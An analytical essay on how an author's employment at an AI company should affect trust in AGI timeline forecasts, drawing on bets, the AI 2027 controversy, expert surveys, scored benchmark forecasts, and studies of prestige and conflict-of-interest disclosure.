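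Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly discussed the argument rather than Sanders's job. Christiano's long critique was about algorithms, brains and chips. When he turned to Sanders's credentials, he asked about the forecasting record, which seemed to him a big part of the evidence for the pair's method, and he wanted to see the list of questions. Christiano had once worked on AI safety at OpenAI himself, so readers could not decide which of the two to believe based on experience at the company.

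Sanders mentioned that, as an OpenAI employee, he could say little about what to expect from its models in the near future. That was the subject on which he had the greatest advantage over his readers, but his knowledge of it would have added little to a twenty-year forecast about chip factories, robots and wars.

Sanders's forecast is also easy to misreport. The figure below 1% is for transformative AGI, so citing him as an OpenAI engineer who thinks AGI itself is that unlikely uses his job to support a claim he didn't make.

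Sanders has also bet money on his view. In 2023, he made a bet with Matthew Barnett, who expects AGI to greatly speed up economic growth. Bryan Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* reproduces the terms. Sanders loses if gross world product or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous peak in any year before 2043. He then owes Barnett whatever $4,000 invested in a stock index fund in July 2023 is worth at that point. Otherwise, Barnett owes him the value of $1,000 invested in the same fund. Caplan, an economist who made a similar bet with Barnett, explained that a fixed dollar sum would be trivial by 2043 if Barnett is right.

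At these odds, the bet is attractive to anyone who puts the chance of such growth below 20%, the break-even point at which 0.2 × $4,000 equals 0.8 × $1,000. Sanders's willingness to take it suggests that he doesn't expect such growth, but someone who thought the chance was 15% could have taken it too. An employee with shares in an AI company might even want this bet as insurance, since it pays out if the growth doesn't happen, which is when the shares are more likely to disappoint.

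Larger stakes would be better evidence of conviction. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Three people staked $60,000 that it will, and two staked $240,000 that it won't, $200,000 of it from one person. The odds are again four to one, so the break-even probability is still 20%, but this bet requires less growth and has a deadline nine years earlier.

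### A former employee and the charge of a funding pitch

Kokotajlo risked much more than Sanders. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Simon Willison, described the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It barred them from ever criticizing the company, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose all the equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, to stay free to criticize OpenAI. He estimated that his equity was worth at least 85% of his family's net worth.

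According to the encyclopedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, Kokotajlo's refusal could have cost him about $2 million, but he confirmed in May 2024 that he still had the equity. Hannah Getahun reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never enforced the provision and that he had been unaware of it. The refusal is still good evidence of Kokotajlo's sincerity, because he expected to lose the equity when he refused. It is much weaker evidence that he is right about AI, and keeping the equity left him with a financial interest in OpenAI's success.

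In August 2025, the blogger SE Gyges argued that *AI 2027* was in effect OpenAI's pitch to investors. OpenAI had lost about $5 billion in 2024 and was trying to raise $40 billion. Gyges thought investing made sense only if future research would earn vastly more than the company's existing products. That happens in the story, where the leading company, OpenBrain, is worth $8 trillion by October 2027. Gyges didn't accuse Kokotajlo of promoting OpenAI on purpose, but thought he couldn't see beyond the company's view of the future, and compared him to people who have recently left a religion and tend to keep most of its beliefs.

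Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, called the claim of bias toward OpenAI completely ridiculous. He pointed out that most of the main authors had never worked at OpenAI or any similar company. Kokotajlo had also held broadly similar views for years before he joined OpenAI in 2022, and in 2021 he published a blog post predicting AI progress up to 2026. Another reader added that the authors say they hope their story won't come true.

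Gyges answered that Kokotajlo's early views explained his general belief that AI would improve itself, but not the particular way this happens in the story. To Gyges, the forecasters seemed to choose the answer OpenAI would prefer whenever they faced an open question, such as whether benchmark scores translate into useful work. When asked what a major disagreement with the company would look like, Gyges suggested believing that language models are the wrong approach altogether, or that AGI is at least ten years away.

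That test is unfair to anyone who has good reasons to expect AGI soon. If language models do lead to AGI, an honest outsider and an OpenAI loyalist might write similar stories. Gyges also conceded that the criticism of the text would have been basically the same if Kokotajlo had never worked at OpenAI. If so, a critic still has to show that the forecast contains a mistake, though Kokotajlo's old job may help explain how it got there.

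Suspicion may also have contributed to Gyges's misreading of the story's claim that AI assistants make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. Gyges took this to mean 50% faster than its competitors, which would flatter OpenAI, and offered to bet any amount against it. A reader pointed out that the comparison was with OpenBrain working without AI assistants, and Gyges admitted the mistake.

*AI 2027* lists "experience at OpenAI" among the grounds for its forecast, in a passage that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. That experience may count in the forecast's favor, but Kokotajlo could also have picked up mistaken assumptions at OpenAI.

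### Chief executives

In January 2025, Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. That month Amodei, by then the chief executive of Anthropic, said he was more confident than ever that powerful AI was two to three years away. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Amodei's period ends in January 2028 and Hassabis's in January 2030, so neither deadline has passed.

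These statements opened an article on the Effective Altruism Forum that argued AGI could arrive by about 2030. A reader objected that company heads have overwhelming reasons to give the shortest timelines they can. The reader wrote that nobody listens very seriously to tobacco executives on the safety of tobacco, or to Elon Musk on the future of Tesla. The article's author replied that the question was about capabilities rather than harm, and that it would be reasonable to ask the car industry how fast cars will be in five years. The reader still wouldn't ask the industry's chief executives, but thought workers and technicians speaking off the record would be a useful, if biased, source.

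Another reader found it suspicious that Amodei had also said "two or three years" in August 2023, when he was talking about a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person during an hour's conversation. His later forecast was for "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030. A forecaster can repeat the same number of years without contradicting himself if he is now predicting a more capable system, though changing the prediction makes his record harder to judge.

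The commenters also disagreed about which of a company's statements to believe. OpenAI reportedly expected revenue of roughly $100 billion to $120 billion in 2029, which looked low for a company that might have AGI by then. The article's author suggested that OpenAI didn't think investors would believe a higher figure. Someone asked in reply whether OpenAI was telling the truth when it said AGI was near and lying when it implied otherwise. Guessing at motives is risky because it lets readers dismiss a statement as tactical whenever it conflicts with their own view of how soon AGI will arrive.

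Forecasters with similar incentives can also disagree a lot. The Information reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, expects AI that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. He needs investors as much as Amodei does, but even his shortest estimate is longer than Amodei's.

### What a job can do to a forecast

An employee may have seen models that the public hasn't. Companies consider this knowledge valuable enough that, according to The Information, they are rushing to stop staff from using it on prediction markets, where bets on one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million. But the knowledge goes out of date quickly. Lifland and Jurkovic thought a company's internal models were probably only about a month ahead of its public ones. A month's lead helps with a forecast for next spring but hardly at all with one for 2043. Knowing which research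 ideas have failed might remain useful for longer.

Secrecy keeps readers from fully benefiting from this knowledge. Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's exit terms but was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. In the LessWrong discussion of his departure, a commenter suggested that trade secrets could explain why some people have surprising views on timelines that they can't discuss. Readers of such a forecast can't tell whether its author is withholding good evidence or has none. A ban on criticism, by contrast, silences the former employees who think least of the company and leaves the others free to speak.

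Money can influence a forecast even when its author isn't lying. A former OpenAI researcher named Ho told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up OpenAI equity was a "huge proportion of my net worth" and that he was stressed about what would happen to it. In the same interview, he argued that AI companies capture only a fraction of the value their models create. This looks like a statement against interest, a claim his financial incentives would discourage. But he had also just founded his own company, so his OpenAI shares were no longer his only stake in how people saw the industry.

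People who have never worked for an AI company can also have money at stake in a forecast. When a reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, the forum article's author replied that his investments already left him heavily exposed to short timelines. He may have made those investments because he expected AGI soon, which would show that he means what he says. But they also give him a financial reason to hope he is right.

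Beliefs also affect who takes a job and who keeps it. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to join a company that aims to build it, so an AI company may be full of people who expect AGI soon even if working there changes nobody's mind. Kokotajlo's views before 2022 fit this explanation. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of extremely powerful AI had left within several months. A survey of those who remained would have missed many of the people most worried about where the technology was heading.

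Colleagues at an AI company hear the same arguments and see the same internal results. Gyges thought this shared exposure was the main way OpenAI's finances could have influenced *AI 2027*. A company gives time and resources to people whose projects look promising, so its staff will see more evidence for rapid progress than against it, even if nobody intends to mislead them.

### Which forecast would suit the company

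To discount a forecast for self-interest, readers need to know which answer would benefit the author's employer. Gyges assumed that short timelines help OpenAI attract investors, which seems right for a company that needs tens of billions of dollars.

AI companies can also benefit from forecasts of long timelines. In June 2024, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, Kokotajlo and other former OpenAI employees signed a letter arguing that leading AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. A company trying to avoid oversight could tell legislators that AGI is decades away and that regulation can wait. Sanders's estimate therefore works against OpenAI's interests with investors but serves them with legislators. The contest's judging criteria also gave Sanders a personal incentive to argue for an unusual number.

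Even warnings can help a company. Gyges argued that nobody can discuss the dangers of a technology without also making it seem valuable. US Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*. When an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, and wondered whether China would pause too. Gyges thought this showed that the story had failed as a warning and had encouraged a race with China. Another reader thought it was a considerable success that Vance hadn't dismissed a pause.

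### How far one insider should move a reader

Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that AGI will arrive soon, using an agreed definition and deadline. She then hears from an insider at an AI company. If AGI really is coming soon, there is a 90% chance that he will say so. If it isn't, there is still a 70% chance that he will say it is, because of his shares, his colleagues and the beliefs that led him to take the job. These numbers are invented, but they describe someone who has real knowledge and a strong bias toward "soon". If he says "soon", Bayes' rule gives the reader a new probability of:

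(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 36%

If he says "not soon", the new probability is:

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.03 / 0.24 = 12.5%

Hearing "soon" raises her estimate of the probability that AGI is near by only six percentage points, because she would hear it in most cases whether or not it was true. She is three times as likely to hear "not soon" if AGI is far away as if it is near, so that answer cuts her estimate by more than half.

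But this depends on the direction of the bias. Suppose instead that the insider wants to calm regulators, and says "not soon" 90% of the time when that is true and 70% of the time when it is false. Hearing "not soon" then lowers her estimate only from 30% to 25%, whereas hearing "soon" would raise it to 56%. A reader who isn't sure what the company wants should expect an effect somewhere in between.

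The 12.5% figure also assumes that she chose the insider before knowing what he would say. If a journalist searches a large staff for someone who doubts that AGI is near, he will probably find one whatever the truth is. The table uses the original numbers and assumes that employees make up their minds independently. In each row, the reader learns only that at least one employee said "not soon".

| Employees searched | Chance of finding a doubter if AGI is near | Chance if it isn't | Reader's new probability that AGI is near |
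|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% | 15% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% | 22% |
| 50 | 99% | Almost 100% | 30% |

A reader learns almost nothing when a journalist finds one doubter among fifty employees. The share of employees who doubt that AGI is near would be much more informative, since it should be about 10% if AGI is near and 30% if it isn't. Sanders chose to enter a contest rather than being picked by a journalist. But people are more likely to pass on a forecast that seems surprising from an OpenAI engineer, so readers should still treat him at least partly as a selected doubter.

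Agreement among insiders can mislead in the opposite direction. Ten insiders who independently said "soon" would raise the reader's estimate from 30% to 84%. If all ten were repeating one view they picked up at work, they would count as one person and raise it only to 36%. Ten colleagues at the same company probably fall between these extremes.

### Judging the argument alone

One response is to ignore who the author is. If readers can check every step of an argument, the author's job gives them no further reason to accept or reject it. The mistake titotal found in the *AI 2027* code would have been a mistake wherever its programmers had worked. The reader who corrected Gyges about OpenBrain took this approach. He doubted he could convince Gyges that AI companies hadn't influenced the forecast, so he kept to errors Gyges could check and arguments that would make sense whoever had written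 the story.

Ignoring affiliation also stops readers from considering it selectively. In the discussion of chief executives, the article's author put little weight on a survey of AI researchers because he thought forecasting and publishing AI research were very different skills. Someone asked why he had then opened with the forecasts of three company heads.

Forecasts of AGI contain many numbers that nobody can derive. Sanders gave a 60% chance that researchers would develop the necessary algorithms in time. He called higher forecasts "completely reasonable", but said he and his co-author struggled to justify anything near 100%. Their argument does not rule out 80%, which would raise the final estimate by a third. Kokotajlo's estimate of the time horizon needed for an automated coder is a similar judgment. Readers who accept such numbers are relying on the author's judgment, so they can reasonably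 ask what experience and incentives shaped it.

Authors also decide which evidence to include. Readers can confirm every fact in a forecast and still miss the ones its author left out, or never came across because of where he worked. They can best guard against this by also reading someone who worked elsewhere and disagrees.

Readers can also replace the unexplained numbers with their own, or with those of a forecaster they trust more, and see whether the answer changes much. This works only if the inputs have clear meanings, and Christiano thought the inputs to the ten-step estimate did not.

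## What surveys, experiments and track records show about affiliation

Surveys so far have found little difference between the forecasts of people in industry and those of other experts. If working for an AI company changes people's forecasts, surveys that cover several kinds of employer should show a difference. They provide much less evidence about the few companies trying to build AGI, whose staff are hard to reach.

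### Industry and academia

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016, most recently in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Like transformative AGI, HLMI includes physical work, but it doesn't require anyone to deploy the machines. Some respondents also forecast when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which the researchers call full automation of labor.

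| Survey | Responses | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first three rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The last comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026, so the newest row shows what researchers thought in December 2024.

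Grace and colleagues compared industry with academia on several questions in 2023, but they did not publish a separate HLMI date for each. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% in both groups. Respondents in industry were slightly more hopeful about the long-run effects of HLMI, giving a median probability of 12.75% to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% in academia. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both groups.

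Some indirect evidence about dates comes from a random sample of 369 respondents. The researchers looked up each person's employer, region, career stage and citations, and checked whether these were related to their forecasts. They reported that people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, but reported no such link for employer. With so few people and such varied answers, they could easily have missed a difference of several years. The "industry" category also covers every kind of company, so a bank's machine learning team counts the same as OpenAI.

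People in industry were less willing to take part, and were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This probably matters little for the overall median. Suppose 20% of respondents worked in industry. With a response rate of 15%, about 33% of non-respondents and 31% of everyone invited would then have worked in industry. If people in industry expected HLMI ten years earlier than others on average, correcting the imbalance would make the survey's average only about a year earlier.

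Such a correction isn't possible for people who were never invited. The 2024 survey went to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six venues in 2023, and 10% replied. Portfolio reports that the survey team warned it had probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. It gives no separate date for people in industry either.

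Question wording has a much larger effect than any difference these surveys have found between employers. Half the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 or 40 years. In 2023, respondents given the first wording put HLMI 17 years away, and those given the second put it 34 years away. Asking about occupations instead of tasks added about seventy years, although machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.

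The researchers assigned the wordings at random, so these effects don't bias a comparison between employers within the survey. But they make it risky to compare a survey with an interview. When a journalist asks a chief executive for a date and compares it with the combined median of 2047, some of the gap may come from how the question was worded.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

A panel that recruits experts from several professions is better suited to comparing the professions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who answer monthly questions about AI for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts. The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on policy.

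Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of groups on the questions about the speed of AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. The experts' professions explained little of their disagreement, which was wide. For example, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that in the panel's forecasts for 2040, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%.

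This is the best available evidence against the idea that industry experts as a group expect much faster progress. But a comparison with about 76 people in a group would often miss a moderate difference. The industry group also includes people from companies that aren't trying to build AGI.

The panel answered a question about AGI itself between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. Compared with the definition of transformative AGI, this one leaves out robots and allows a higher cost, but requires better than ordinary human performance.

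Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then estimated the year, assuming that this happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, on that assumption, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who are selected for their excellent records in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

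Multiplying by 80% gives the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 as about 40%, and the total reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another. The institute's post on the results gives a single figure for all the experts, so it doesn't show whether panelists from industry expect AGI sooner.

The superforecasters qualified through their forecasting records rather than through jobs in AI, yet their date was slightly earlier than the experts'. A forecast of AGI around 2050 can therefore be explained without an AI company's influence, but this comparison doesn't explain dates before 2030. Wladawsky-Berger contrasts the panel with the heads of leading AI companies, who predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The industry experts on the panel were not much more optimistic than the rest, so working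 in the industry probably doesn't account for the executives' dates by itself. Those dates might also reflect the executives' position at the top of a company, their access to unreleased models, or a less demanding definition of "human-level".

An early figure from the panel also shows how a survey's wording can mislead. Wladawsky-Berger reported that the average expert gave only a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the institute had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched events, and the average answer was 23%. The institute corrected its report after criticism from titotal, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* explains. An expert who is certain that progress will be slow might still expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. The question about AGI has a similar complication, because panelists have to predict both what AI will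 be able to do and what their colleagues will agree to call AGI.

### Who chooses to work on AGI

A longer record of predictions seemed at first to show that expertise makes no difference. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those of predictions that had already failed.

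That resemblance is a reason for caution about expert dates, but it doesn't prove that the latest ones are wrong. If people always predict that an event is twenty years away, the predictions made twenty years before it happens will be right. The collection was also made up of published statements rather than a random sample, and people who think AI is a century away seldom write articles saying so.

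In *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, researchers at AI Impacts later divided the same predictions more finely and found that people who worked specifically on AGI expected human-level AI earlier than other AI researchers did. The gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of each group, and at least about sixty years between the least optimistic. Futurists were about as optimistic as the AGI researchers.

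Selection would produce this pattern, since people who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns for the same reason that surveys of researchers may contain too many optimists. Better knowledge would also produce the pattern, if AGI is near and the people working on it can see that. Selection is somewhat more plausible because the futurists reached similar dates without the researchers' technical knowledge.

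The way respondents are selected can strongly affect a survey's results, even when they don't share an employer. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, to predict AI progress during that year. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Their median date for HLMI was 2030, while the median among researchers who answered an AI Impacts survey at almost the same time was 2042.

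Both surveys defined HLMI as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, although AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the AI Digest question as covering only cognitive tasks. This difference in scope might explain part of the twelve-year gap. Most of the rest probably comes from who reads AI Digest. Three quarters of AI Digest's respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

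A study that followed people before and after they joined or left an AI company could separate the effect of the job from the beliefs that led them to take it. The institute's panel might eventually allow this, because it questions the same people repeatedly. By May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both the first and eighth waves of questions. A difference that appeared only after people changed jobs would be much better evidence that a company influences its staff than any comparison made at one moment.

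### Scores on questions with answers

The AI Digest survey also provides one of the few sets of scored forecasts about AI. Respondents predicted the best results AI systems would reach by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks, along with AI companies' revenue, OpenAI's ratings of its models' dangers, and public concern about technology. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure, at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
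|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

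The benchmark forecasts were good for a year of rapid change, and the largest error, on Cybench, was an underestimate. The one overestimate, on SWE-bench, may be partly due to flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI later audited 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, so a model that hadn't seen the answers could hardly have scored 88%.

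Respondents did worse on revenue. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the total for OpenAI and Anthropic was about $6.4 billion. Even someone who knew this and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

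Epoch AI did not compare employees of AI companies with other respondents, so its survey can't show whether insiders forecast better. Insiders may still have an advantage on some of its questions. An OpenAI employee might have known that the starting figure for revenue was out of date. Many outsiders expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench for fear of scrutiny, and someone inside a company could have better judged whether that would happen.

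OpenAI's danger ratings would have favored its staff even more, because OpenAI decides them. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that it would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for AI autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. An employee who predicted this correctly might have known what colleagues were planning. That would count as forecasting skill on a question about OpenAI, but it wouldn't carry over to predicting the date of AGI.

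When respondents expected HLMI to arrive made no clear difference to their scores on the benchmark questions. Those who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and a gap this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Readers therefore can't use these scores to decide which group is right about HLMI.

### Experts and superforecasters on AI benchmarks

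An earlier tournament allows a comparison between subject experts and skilled generalists, but not between forecasters with different employers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited superforecasters and experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons and other risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the questions settled by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

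| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave the actual results more than twice as much probability. Familiarity with AI seems to have helped them. Across all the settled questions, including those about other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found no clear link between accuracy on these short-run questions and estimates of the risk of human extinction. Four questions about AI in one period of fast progress are a small sample, and anyone who habitually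 expected fast progress would have done well on all of them.

By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts did. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked when METR's 80% time horizon would reach eight hours, the median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so it would reach eight hours in early 2027 if it doubled every four months.

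The same panelists predicted the longest horizon by the end of 2026, with a median of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. So before some panelists had answered, AI had already made most of the progress they expected for the rest of the year. These results give little support to the worry that experts exaggerate AI progress, since most of the large errors were underestimates.

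Forecasts of benchmarks are a poor test of forecasts of AGI, because people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much progress toward AGI they infer from a high benchmark score. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so he is an industry insider with a long timeline.

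Cotra came third among the 421 respondents to the AI Digest survey, although her 2020 model had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. Her rank shows that she predicted 2025 well from the end of 2024, but a high rank can't show whether anyone's current median is right, including hers. Nobody inside or outside the AI companies has yet shown skill at predicting when AGI will arrive, because AGI by any of the stricter definitions hasn't arrived and most of the predicted dates are still in the future.

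### Famous authors and disclosed funding

Readers who can't check a forecaster's record have to rely on other signs of quality, and experiments in other fields show how strongly an author's name can affect readers' judgment. In *Nobel and Novice*, Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the same finance paper, written by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known early-career researcher. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only his co-author's, and some neither.

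Of the reviewers who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw the unknown author's name. People who saw Smith's name in the invitation were also more willing to review the paper. The gap of 42 percentage points between the two names is hard to justify when specialists could read the whole paper, though Smith's name may have been useful evidence about things they couldn't check, such as whether the data were sound. Huber and colleagues used only one paper, so the effect could be smaller for work whose quality is more obvious.

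Disclosed funding can lower trust, just as a famous name raises it. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested this in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*. They sent 503 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials with high, medium or low rigor, and 269 responded. Each summary listed the funder as a drug company or the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or listed no funder.

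The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones. Compared with a trial of medium rigor, a highly rigorous one roughly tripled the odds that they would be willing to prescribe the drug, and one of low rigor cut the odds by 36%. Naming a drug company as the funder cut the odds by 32% compared with naming no funder, almost as much as the drop from medium to low rigor. Compared with NIH funding, company funding cut the odds by nearly half. If half the doctors would prescribe a drug after an NIH trial, only about a third would after an identical trial funded by a company.

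The discount was about the same at every level of rigor, so company funding counted against even the most rigorous trials. Doctors have some reason for this discount. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 studies that compared trials by funder. Company-funded research reported favorable results for a treatment 27% more often than research with other funding. Differences in trial quality, as measured by standard checks, didn't account for the gap.

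Disclosure can also affect the person who makes it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked 147 students to play a game in which some estimated how much money was in a jar of coins after seeing it briefly from a distance. Others could examine the jar closely and then advised them. The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimates were accurate, and others more when the estimates were high. When advisers gained from high estimates, the researchers told some of the estimators about this conflict of interest.

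| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16 | $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their advice by $4, so the estimates still went up. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice, or because the warning made exaggeration seem fair. The disclosure left the estimators with less money and the advisers with more.

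### Applying these results to AI forecasts

When an OpenAI engineer publishes a forecast, OpenAI's name suggests both expertise, as Smith's did, and a financial interest, as a drug company's does. The experiments studied these two effects separately, so they can't show which is larger for AI forecasts, and the answer probably differs between readers.

Doctors also know which result a drug company wants, and they can draw on hundreds of trials to see how much company funding changes the findings. Readers of AI forecasts have neither advantage, because an AI company could gain from either a short or a long timeline, and there is no set of settled AGI forecasts from which to calculate how far its staff are usually off. Any particular discount for affiliation is therefore a guess.

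An author's name and employer may influence readers of AGI forecasts even more than they influenced the doctors and reviewers. The doctors could judge a trial's quality from its summary, but readers of a forecast often have to take its numbers on trust.

The coin experiment resembles AI forecasting in that the adviser has seen something the other person hasn't. But the advisers in the experiment were strangers with no reputation to protect, and they were paid directly for high estimates. An AI researcher who publishes under his own name can expect people to bring up his forecast for years. Disclosure might still make some authors feel free to argue harder for their employer's view.

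Stock analysts offer a closer comparison, because they make forecasts and their employers can profit from optimism. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied companies that had recently gone public. Some analysts worked for the banks that had organized the share sale, and might have known those companies better than any other outsider. The shares they recommended nevertheless did worse than those recommended by analysts at other banks, and investors did not fully allow for the bias.

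In that market, the conflict of interest hurt analysts' accuracy more than inside knowledge helped it. That might not be true at an AI company, where knowledge of unreleased models could help more. Michaely and Womack could answer the question for analysts because they could soon tell from share prices who had been right. A survey that recorded where each forecaster worked could allow a similar test of AI companies' staff within a year or two, using forecasts of benchmarks and revenue.

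Researchers could run an experiment on readers sooner. They could attribute an AI forecast to an OpenAI engineer, a professor or no one, and also vary whether it predicts AGI soon and how well the author supports it. If the name mattered much less when readers could see the full model, that would suggest they were using the name to fill in missing information. If it mattered just as much, explaining forecasts better would do little to overcome readers' suspicions.
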